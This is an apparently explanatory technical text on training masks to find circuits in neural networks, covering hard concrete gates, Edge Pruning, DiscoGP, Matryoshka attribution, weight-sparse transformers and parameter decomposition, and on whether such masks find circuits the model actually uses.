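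One solution is to choose the mask at random. If each component is on with some probability, the average loss changes smoothly as the probabilities change. In principle, a researcher could run the model with random masks and raise the probabilities of the components that are on in the masks that do well. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, point out that gradient estimates made this way vary a great deal from sample to sample. They instead use random gates that are often exactly 0 or 1 but sometimes fall in between, where gradient descent can use the slope of the loss.

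### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues designed these gates to remove weights from a network during its training. Researchers looking for circuits keep the weights fixed and train only the gates. Each gate has one trainable number, log α, and takes a new random value at every training step:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute **s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + log α) / β)**, where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
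3. Stretch the result to the range from γ to ζ: **s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ**.
4. Clip it: **z = min(1, max(0, s̄))**.

The result, z, is the gate. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that gradient descent changes only α, which controls how likely the gate is to be zero. The other three numbers are fixed. The limits γ and ζ lie just outside the range from 0 to 1, for example at −0.1 and 1.1. The temperature β controls how strongly the values cluster near the two ends.

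Stretching and clipping allow the gate to reach 0 exactly, which s alone never does. These are three draws with log α = 0, β = 2/3 and limits of −0.1 and 1.1:

| u | s | Stretched | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

**P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ / ζ))**

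With the same settings, −γ / ζ is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.091, and its logarithm is −2.40. Multiplying by β gives −1.60, so the probability that the gate is nonzero is sigmoid(1.60), or about 0.83. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in 17 per cent of draws, exactly 1 in another 17 per cent by symmetry, and fractional in the remaining 66 per cent.

A draw that lands on 0 or 1 provides no performance gradient for log α, because a small change in log α would leave the gate clipped at the same value. That gradient comes from the fractional draws, which also make it possible for a component to return after training has nearly excluded it. At log α = −3, the gate is still at least partly open in 20 per cent of draws, so log α can rise again if the component turns out to be useful. Without the noise, a gate clipped at 0 would stay at 0 because it would receive no performance gradient.

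### The price of keeping a component

The full objective combines performance with size:

**loss = average mismatch with the full model + λ × Σ P(zᵢ ≠ 0)**

The mismatch is often the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked and full models. The sum is the expected number of components that are at least partly open, and λ is the penalty for each one. Because the sum comes from a formula rather than the random draws, it always has a slope.

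The penalty for an open gate is the same however far the gate is open. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the gate's value, would be half as large for a gate at 0.5 as for one at 1. Training could then reduce the penalty by turning many components down instead of switching a few off.

In the toy model, L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e, suppose the mismatch is (L − 3)² and the reference value is zero. Keeping all five components, only a and c, or only d gives L = 3 in each case, with penalties of 5λ, 2λ and λ. The empty mask has no penalty but a mismatch of 9, so for any λ below 9 the best mask keeps only d, even though e cancels d's contribution in the intact model. A mask with a low loss therefore may not show how the model computes its output.

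Choosing λ takes trial and error, since nobody knows beforehand how many components a given price will leave. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, set a target size instead. If s is the share of connections removed so far and t is the target share, their penalty is

**λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²**

Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the pressure to reach the target grows for as long as the mask misses it. The target is the fraction of connections to remove, and it rises steadily from 0 during training. Runs usually end slightly short of it, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, even though 1 already means removing every connection.

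### Straight-through gradients and annealed sigmoids

With a *straight-through* gradient, the mask is exactly 0 or 1 whenever the model runs. When computing the gradient, training treats each rounded mask value as if it were the unrounded score, though Louizos and colleagues note that the resulting gradient is biased.

To see why in the toy model, suppose a single gate m controls both a and b, so that the redundant term is min(1, 2m). Switching the gate on raises L by 1. The slope is 2 when the gate is off and 0 when it is on. If the gate is on in 90 per cent of runs, the average slope is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2, a fifth of the true effect. With a penalty of 0.5 per open gate, training would push the gate towards closing even though keeping it open adds 1 to L.

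Li and Janson avoid this bias with an algorithm they call *uniform gradient sampling*. Each connection has a trained probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On most runs its gate is exactly 0 or 1, but with probability θ(1 − θ) the gate takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only these fractional runs contribute slopes. As with integrated gradients, averaging the slope evenly from 0 to 1 gives the exact difference between off and on when the other gates are held fixed. For min(1, 2m), this average is 1, which is correct.

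Uniform sampling found smaller circuits for the same loss than hard concrete gates, greedy search or edge attribution patching on IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, with every replacement Li and Janson used. One of its IOI circuits had 385 connections and a KL divergence of 0.220 under counterfactual ablation. The smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, the greedy search, had about twice as many connections. Uniform sampling and hard concrete gates can both train the constants for optimal ablation together with the mask, which is impractical in a greedy search.

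An *annealed sigmoid* sets each gate to sigmoid(score / temperature), with no randomness, and lowers the temperature during training. Arora and colleagues tested a version that lowers it from 50 to 0.1. A component with a score of 1 has a gate of 0.505 at the start, when training can still move it easily, and 0.99995 at the end. By then the sigmoid's slope is almost zero, so an early mistake is difficult to reverse.

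### What rounding can change

A mask trained without straight-through gradients usually has to be rounded before it specifies a circuit, and the rounded mask may perform differently. Suppose training on the toy model ends with c at 1, d at 1/3 and the other gates at 0. The soft mask gives L = 2 + 1 = 3, a perfect match. Rounding at a threshold of 0.5 removes d and gives 2, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps all of d and gives 5. No threshold gives 3, because the match depended on using a third of d.

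Hard concrete gates reduce this problem but don't remove it. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use

**final gate = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α) × (ζ − γ) + γ))**

With limits of −0.1 and 1.1, the deterministic gate is exactly 0 when log α is below −2.40, exactly 1 when it is above 2.40, and fractional in between. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log α = 0. With β = 2/3, a gate at log α = 0.1 is non-zero in 85 per cent of training draws, and one at −0.1 in 82 per cent. The two gates behave almost identically in training, but rounding keeps the first component and discards the second.

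Lowering the temperature makes sampled mask values between 0 and 1 rarer, but it also makes nonzero gradients less frequent. It is safer to round the mask values to 0 or 1 and test the resulting circuit on prompts not used in training. Bhaskar and colleagues do this with separate training, validation and test prompts, whereas earlier studies had often scored circuits on the same prompts used to find them.

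### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues apply hard concrete gates to the connections between components. A head may send useful information to one later component and irrelevant information to another, and a mask over connections can keep the first and remove the second. The input to component i becomes

**input to i = Σ [zⱼᵢ × yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × ỹⱼ]**

Here yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j in the masked run, ỹⱼ is its output on a counterfactual prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the gate on the connection from j to i. The ordinary residual stream cannot support a separate gate for each connection, because every later component reads the same sum. Edge Pruning instead keeps the outputs in a list, which takes more memory but lets each component receive its own mixture.

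In addition to the gates on connections, the method trains one gate per component that can cut all of that component's outgoing connections at once. Training with connection gates alone had difficulty reaching very small circuits. The target for the number of connections removed applies only to the connection gates, since the component gates can only remove more.

The printed formula differs from that of Louizos and colleagues in a way that matters for reproducing the method. It multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves log α outside the scaling. With log α = 0 and the same limits, this would make a gate non-zero in 97 per cent of draws instead of 83.

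On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that matched GPT-2 small as closely as an ACDC circuit with over 2.65 times as many connections. The advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template. Edge Pruning also recovered exactly the correct connections in two small transformers that Tracr had compiled from known programs. This is the clearest evidence that the method can find a correct circuit, though the two models are far simpler than a trained language model.

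The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million connections. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", either after a written instruction or after three worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one mask for each type of prompt:

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
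| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Those in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

They conclude that the model relies largely on the same mechanism in both settings. Each circuit's accuracy on the other type of prompt supports this more strongly than the overlap does. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one connection on average, but any two circuits that read a prompt and produce an answer might share many, so a circuit for an unrelated task would have been a better comparison. The remaining gaps, such as 87.25 against 68.25 per cent, mean that some connections may still be specific to one setting.

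Random starting values had little effect on how small or faithful the circuits were, but the runs may have kept different edges. The earlier tests of redundant edges showed that Edge Pruning can choose different substitutes and still reach a similar score.

### DiscoGP

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) masks both connections and individual weights, the numbers inside each component. Its algorithm, DiscoGP, uses random gates with straight-through gradients, so each gate is exactly 0 or 1 whenever the model runs, and anything masked out is multiplied by zero.

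They argue that neither a weight mask nor a connection mask is enough alone. On IOI, a weight mask kept only 1.87 per cent of the weights but left 93.6 per cent of the components and all the connections in place. A connection mask removes connections but leaves every weight inside the surviving components. However, masking weights is more invasive than gating a component's output, because it can make a head compute something it never computes in the intact model.

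The loss has three parts:

**loss = faithfulness + λc × completeness + λs × sparsity**

The faithfulness term is low when the circuit gives high probability to the full model's answer. The completeness term is low when everything outside the circuit gives equal probability to all possible answers. The sparsity term is the average sigmoid score of the weight gates plus the average sigmoid score of the connection gates.

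The completeness term addresses redundant components. In the toy model, keeping a and c gives L = 3, but the remaining components give 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 and still favour the right name. Moving b into the circuit leaves L = 0, a tie, so the term rewards keeping both a and b. It does not rule out a circuit of d alone, which gives L = 3 and also leaves a tie, 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

With masks on both weights and connections, DiscoGP found a circuit that predicted the right name on every IOI test prompt using 1.79 per cent of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.03 per cent of its connections. The rest of the model scored 49.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. For factual questions, the circuit was 98.5 per cent accurate and the rest of the model was 0.31 per cent accurate.

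ACDC's circuit scored only 51.6 per cent on the same IOI test, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that methods based on replacement values find unfaithful circuits. They mainly argue that these values preserve too much of the original signals. On IOI, the signals passing along connections had an average cosine similarity of 0.943 to their replacements under mean ablation, and 0.996 when the replacements came from another prompt.

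We would expect high similarity from closely matched prompts, though, and the small remaining difference can still decide which name is right. The test also zeroed everything outside a circuit that ACDC had chosen using other replacement values. Miller and colleagues found that such a mismatch can make a search look worse than it is. Testing with zeros may also explain why DiscoGP kept every MLP block and more early-layer heads than the published IOI circuit, since the circuit then has to produce a name as well as choose the right one.

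In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a later study, Chen and colleagues trained only the method's connection masks, because a circuit made of connections is easier to analyse and to compare with ACDC's. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses both kinds of mask on models that process sound.

### Masks over features in Gemma 9B

A mask can also select features from a sparse autoencoder. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, places four autoencoders about 10 layers apart in the residual stream, which avoids training several for every layer. The mask covers each feature at each token position, and training gradually suppresses the less useful features while keeping the circuit's logit difference close to the model's. Removed features take their mean values.

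On all the tasks tested, these masks needed fewer features than integrated gradients to reach the same faithfulness. The report attributes this to choosing features jointly, whereas integrated gradients scores each feature separately and keeps those above a threshold. One circuit reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

In one task, Gemma predicts what Python will do when a program looks up a name in a dictionary. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, so the researchers put the name in the dictionary as a value instead of a key. Python would report an error, but the full model gave 66 per cent probability to a number and 8 per cent to the error. This is stronger evidence than the faithfulness score because the circuit led to a new prediction that held in the full model. The approach does not show where the model computes a feature, because anything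 needed at the end has to pass through every later autoencoder.

### Matryoshka attribution

With a fixed price or target, each training run produces a circuit of roughly one size, and a researcher who wants another size has to train again. *Matryoshka attribution*, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains one ranking for all sizes. Each of the n components has a score, initially 0, and every training step does the following:

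1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to n − 1.
2. Set each gate to **αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)**, with the same c for every component, chosen so that the gates add up to k.
3. Run the model with these gates, taking the reference values from a counterfactual prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favour the original prompt's answer.

Raising c opens every gate further, so only one value of c gives the required total, and the algorithm finds it by repeatedly narrowing a range. The budget takes the place of a sparsity penalty. Suppose the toy model's components have the scores below. The required c is −1.22 for a budget of 2 and 0.25 for a budget of 3:

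| Component | Score | Gate at k = 2 | Gate at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| c | 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| a | 0 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| b | 0 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| e | −5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Every gate rises with the budget, and their order never changes. After training, the researcher keeps the k highest-scoring components completely and replaces the others, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Rounding still matters because the gates can be far from 0 and 1 during training, as those for a and b are here.

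Nesting can rule out the best circuit of a given size. If the aim is to match the toy model's L of 3, the best single component is d, but the best pair is c with either a or b, and no pair containing d gives 3. If the aim is to make L as large as possible, nesting doesn't have this problem, because adding d, then c, then a or b gives the best circuit at each size. The problem may be small in real models. Arora and colleagues found that masks trained separately for different sizes were nearly nested, and the Gemma report found the same across 10 penalty strengths.

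### Why the first step resembles integrated gradients

At each step, the change in a component's score is proportional to

**αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) × (effect of gate i − weighted average effect)**

A gate's effect is the slope of the quantity being maximized with respect to that gate, and the average weights each effect by αᵢ(1 − αᵢ). Components near the cutoff change the most, because α(1 − α) is largest at 0.5. Subtracting the average means a component moves up the ranking only if opening its gate helps more than opening a typical competitor's.

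At the first step all the scores are 0, so every gate equals k / n. Drawing k at random therefore sets every gate to the same random value between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients averages slopes along the same path, with all the gates rising together from 0 to 1.

The toy model confirms the connection. With L as the quantity to maximize, averaging the first update over budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives these results at a learning rate of 1:

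| Component | Path average | Path average minus the mean, 0.6 | Average first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| b | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| c | 2 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| d | 3 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| e | −3 | −3.6 | −0.72 |

Every update is 0.2 times the centred path average. Arora and colleagues prove the general version of this result. With many components, the factor approaches 1/6 and the path average weights each point t by 6t(1 − t), so the middle of the path counts most. This weighting doesn't change the result here, because the slopes for a and b drop to 0 exactly halfway along the path.

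The proof applies to plain gradient descent. Arora and colleagues mostly use Adam, a common variant that rescales each update. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends on how often a component's effect exceeds the average along the path, not on the size of the difference. After the first step the gates take different values, and the method, unlike integrated gradients, measures each component while the gates of better-ranked components are more open.

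### Comparison with masks trained to be hard

Arora and colleagues also work out what would happen if the model ran with an exact top-k mask and used straight-through gradients. Each step would add each component's attribution patching estimate, calculated with the current mask in place. The updates would no longer favour components near the cutoff or subtract the average effect. They would also have the same problem with flat slopes, so in the toy model, component a would gain nothing from any step in which b was on.

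The experiments compared Matryoshka attribution with hard concrete gates and annealed sigmoids on two measures. One averages faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and mostly reflects large circuits. The other, *compactness*, measures how often a circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight.

When trained for a single size, both older kinds of mask were less compact than even attribution patching. A stronger sparsity penalty made them more compact but lowered their average faithfulness. Combining masks trained at many sizes improved both compactness and faithfulness, but the combined masks still did worse than Matryoshka attribution and used about 50 times as much computation.

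This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is responsible, because the methods differ in the shape of the gate, the random budget and the penalty. A narrower test changed only how often each budget was drawn. Drawing small budgets more often made the circuits more compact than those from integrated gradients, but lowered average faithfulness somewhat. The ranking therefore still depends on which circuit sizes the researcher considers most important.

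## Can a trained mask find a circuit that the model does not use?

Training a mask favours small sets of components that give the right output, even if the full model does not produce it that way. With zero as the reference value and a small price per component, the best mask for the toy model, L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e, keeps only d. At a price of 0.1, for example, training minimizes

**cost = (L − 3)² + 0.1 × (number of components kept)**

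Seven of the 32 possible masks match the full model's L of 3 exactly. Six of them keep c, at least one of a and b, and either both or neither of d and e. The seventh keeps only d. The table compares the costs of several masks:

| Components kept | L | Mismatch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, c, d, e | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a, c | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
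| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The training objective is lowest when the mask keeps only d, even though e cancels d in the full model. Component d even passes the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, because keeping only d gives L = 3 and removing d from the intact model gives L = 0, a tie between the two names.

A weaker search would avoid this mistake, so a better optimizer can find a less faithful circuit. A greedy search that starts with all five components and removes one at a time would first drop a or b, which lowers the objective to 0.4. Removing any other component then raises the objective, so the search stops with four components, including d and e. Gradient descent can continue past this point because it moves all the gates at once. If a is already off and the gates of b, c and e fall together from 1 to 0, L stays at 3 while the penalty shrinks.

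### Masks over random weights

A mask can create an ability that the network never had. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask, which set some weights to zero and left the others unchanged. Without a mask, these networks do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent on both tests. With a trained mask, accuracy reached 95.3 per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 65.3 per cent on small photographs (CIFAR-10) in the deepest network tested. Scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones raised these figures to 97.8 and 76.3 per cent. Training the weights normally gave 97.7 and 78.3 per cent.

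In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended this to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They kept 30 per cent of the random weights in a large network, Wide ResNet-50, and reached 73.3 per cent accuracy. ResNet-34, a smaller network with about as many weights as they had kept, reached the same accuracy after normal training. Their best result used weights of equal size with random signs, and accuracy was 68.0 per cent with weights drawn from a normal distribution.

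Their explanation is that a large network has so many subsets that some will work by accident. If a given subset works with probability q and there are S subsets, then

**probability that none works = (1 − q)^S**

This treats the subsets as independent, which they are not, but it shows how quickly the odds change. If q is one in a trillion, a network with 40 weights has about 1.1 trillion subsets, and the probability that none works is about a third. With 45 weights, it is practically zero. Consistent with this, Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results by keeping between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights, where the number of possible subsets is largest. Widening the network also helped, even when they kept the same number of weights.

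High accuracy after masking is therefore weak evidence that the network could already do the task. But these masks had millions of entries, while a mask over the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small has 156. Accidental circuits in random networks also don't mean that circuits in trained networks are accidental. A researcher needs to know how much of the result the mask could have produced without the model's training.

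### Random encoders as a control

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) measured this directly in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They wanted an alternative to ordinary probes, which may learn a task themselves instead of detecting what the model already represents. Their method uses hard concrete gates to remove neurons from the language model BERT and trains a simple output layer along with the mask.

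They compared this mask with an ordinary probe on three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical links between words (parsing) and recognising names. They repeated each test on two randomised copies of BERT. One kept BERT's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, but had random weights in all its layers. The other had only random weights. A good method should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones.

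| Task | Method | Trained model | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is better than the probe at finding what a model has learned and less able to learn a task on its own. The first claim fits the results on all three tasks. The second has weaker support, because the mask outscored the probe on both random models for parts of speech and on one of them for parsing. The mask scored much lower than the probe only on names in the completely random model.

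Comparing the mask's own scores across models is more useful. The mask scored higher on BERT with trained layers than on a copy with random layers, by 32.6 points for parsing, 19.9 for names and only 5.9 for parts of speech. A score of 93.4 on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence of what the layers compute. The small gain makes sense because the word itself often reveals its part of speech, and the copy with random layers still had trained embeddings.

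The remaining weights were also concentrated in particular layers of the trained model, with those for parts of speech earliest and those for names latest, but were spread evenly in the model with random layers. This pattern would be unlikely if training the mask built a solution from whatever weights were available.

Random networks are still an incomplete control. They show what a mask can build from random parts, but a trained model contains useful parts, such as neurons that detect names, which a mask might combine in ways the model does not.

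### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how the model is trained. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many entries.

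They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they trained an on-or-off mask over the model's *nodes*, using a variant of the straight-through gradient. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's internal vectors, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They set each removed node to its mean value over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

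Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the full model's performance, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

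As component d shows, passing both tests is not enough to prove that the model uses a circuit. But some of the evidence comes from the unpruned model. One circuit decides whether to close one or two brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the full model does this, a long list should dilute the signal and make it close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close one bracket too many. Mask training did not optimize for either result, so they are much stronger evidence than the size of the circuit.

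Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. They would prefer *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test in which a discarded node should be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its mean, but early results suggested that this was much harder to satisfy. They still defend mean ablation because moving a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than it helps.

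That is probably true of an ablation chosen at random, but training a mask selects for the exceptions. In the toy model, most masks give the wrong L, and the search picks the mask with the lowest penalty from those that give the right one. The small share of ablations that help by accident can therefore determine the result.

### A replication with a nonsense task

A 2026 replication tested whether this happens in practice by training weight-sparse models on short stories and looking for circuits for three language tasks. In one task, the model had to follow a phrase such as "when Rita went out" with the matching pronoun. The main finding mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks, and some of them did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable.

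The replication then changed the pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This pattern makes no sense in English, and training would not have rewarded it. Even so, a mask that kept about 30 nodes brought the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of over 95 per cent for the nonsense answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

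The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a circuit the model uses is easier to find than an invented one. But 30 nodes is still very few. If a model had 10,000 nodes, there would be about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 of them and 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30, so even a small circuit can come from a search over a huge number of candidates. The nonsense circuit presumably also relies on nodes that distinguish men's names from women's, so an interpretable node is weak evidence that the model uses the whole circuit.

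The answer depends partly on the training objective. Gao and colleagues and the replication trained masks so that the masked model gave the right answers, whether or not the full model did. A mask trained to match the full model's output, as in Edge Pruning, could not reach a low loss by giving the right answers on the nonsense task, because the full model does not give them. But matching the output does not solve the problem in the toy model, where d alone matches L perfectly.

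The replication also compared what nodes did before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head in the pronoun task found the name by attending strongly to it. The pruned circuit left out this step. It kept none of the nodes that control where the head attends, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the nodes that carried information through the head responded strongly to names and barely to anything else.

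Other nodes had different roles after pruning. In a simplified version of IOI, one node in the pruned model indicated the gender of the first name and suppressed "him" when that name was a woman's. In the full model, the same node's value at the end of the prompt did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An explanation based on activations in the pruned model would have been wrong about both nodes in the full model.

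Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the model. Each IOI prompt named two people, and the correct completion was a pronoun that matched the first. In the prompts used for pruning, one person was always a man and the other a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender.

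The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must largely have used the first name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which shows that they implemented a rule the model does not rely on.

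This last failure comes partly from the prompts, on which both rules give the same answers. Adding same-gender prompts would rule out the wrong rule. More varied inputs would also help in the toy model. On a prompt where c outputs 0, the full model gives L = 1, but a mask that keeps only d still gives L = 3.

The replication shows that a search for the smallest circuit with a low loss can produce convincing but misleading explanations, and that choosing a replacement value because it makes circuits smaller may make this worse. It does not show that the published circuits are wrong, because it used zero ablation where Gao and colleagues used means, and the models and tasks also differed. Its author switched to zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, but later suggested that means might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

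The replication is evidence against this way of pruning models with sparse weights, but not against training them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead of extracting a circuit for each task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

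### The normalisation loophole

The final normalisation step causes part of the problem, and it also contributes to self-repair. Pruning removes most of what layers add to the residual stream, which makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size magnifies what remains.

Suppose the stream has two entries. The first supports the right answer, and the second holds everything else. In the full model they are 1 and 10, so the stream's length is about 10.05 and the first entry becomes 0.10 after normalisation. A pruned circuit that writes only 0.2 to each entry has a stream of length 0.28, and the first entry becomes 0.71. The first entry is a fifth of its full-model value before normalisation but about seven times its full-model value afterwards.

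A researcher can close this loophole by *freezing* the normalisation, which means keeping the full model's divisor. In the example, the first entry would then be 0.2 / 10.05, or about 0.02, so the circuit would need more components to reach the same result. The replication found that circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss when the normalisation was frozen.

Freezing the normalisation did not reliably make circuits more faithful. In the larger of two models tested on IOI, circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts with freezing, but in the smaller model they generalised worse. The replication tuned the training settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run that used it.

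Gao and colleagues make a similar adjustment after pruning by rescaling and shifting the circuit's logits to fit the task. This can turn a weak preference for the right answer into a confident one. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

### Ablating discarded components in any combination

In replies to the replication, researchers who work on decomposing models blamed a more general problem, that many components in a large network matter individually but have effects that cancel in some combinations. Mask training only has to find one combination that gives the right output when everything outside the circuit is off. The researchers proposed testing many combinations of the discarded components instead. If those components are irrelevant, the output should not change with which of them are on or off.

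In the toy model, a mask that keeps only d discards a, b, c and e, which can be on or off in 16 combinations. L is 3 in only four of them, the one where all four components are off and the three where c, e and at least one of a and b are on. In the other 12, L ranges from 0 to 6. If the mask instead keeps a, c, d and e, it discards only b, and L is 3 whether b is on or off.

| Components kept | Combinations of the rest | Combinations with L = 3 | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
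|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 16 | 4 | 3.5 | 9 |
| a, c | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 |
| c, d, e | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| a, c, d, e | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest circuits that pass consist of c, d, e and either a or b, so the test does not determine which of the redundant pair to choose.

It is less obvious that a circuit should have to include d and e. If d and e cancel on every input, a and c alone explain every output. But a researcher who relied on that explanation might delete e and expect nothing to change, when deleting it would double L from 3 to 6. The simpler circuit may be enough to predict the model's normal outputs, but the stricter test is better for predicting the effects of changing the model.

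Testing every combination is impossible in a real model, so a researcher can either sample them at random or search for the worst. Random sampling minimizes the average mismatch, so a rare failure adds little to the total of mismatch and size penalty. If the penalty per component in the toy model were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the circuit with the lowest total under random ablation would be c, d and e, at 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15. Keeping a as well would give 1.2. An adversarial search uses the worst mismatch instead of the average, which raises the total for c, d and e to 1.9, so the circuit that keeps a has the lower total.

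### Parameter decomposition

*Parameter decomposition* builds this requirement into the search for components. It splits a model's weights into many simple pieces and aims to explain each output with as few as possible. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' version (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026), each piece reads one direction from a layer's input and writes one direction to its output. The pieces for a weight matrix add up to the original matrix, apart from a remainder that training keeps small.

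A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If its estimate is g, the method multiplies the piece by

**m = g + (1 − g) × r**

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays on. A piece with g = 0 can take any strength, and training requires the model's output to stay close to the original whatever its strength is. Training also pushes the importance values down, so a piece keeps a high value only if changing it would damage the output.

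The toy model illustrates the reason Bushnaq and colleagues give for this rule. If two pieces can be removed together but not separately, perhaps because they push the output in opposite directions, both count as important. A rule that removed all the unimportant pieces at once might discard both.

*Stochastic parameter decomposition*, introduced in 2025, draws r at random. The 2026 method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, also uses gradient ascent to find values of r that change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 (2.1 per cent) were important at any one token.

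The full model's loss on new text was 2.71. With random ablations it rose to 2.84, a level the model had first reached after about 27 per cent of its training computation. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero and removing all the others completely gave 2.94. The loss was higher because random ablations leave the unimportant pieces at half strength on average, and removing them completely still does some harm. A mask trained in the usual way would probably have a lower loss with complete removal than with random ablations, because it only has to work when everything else is off.

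The adversarial results depend heavily on how long the search runs. The table gives the KL divergence between the original output and the output under the ablations that the search found:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

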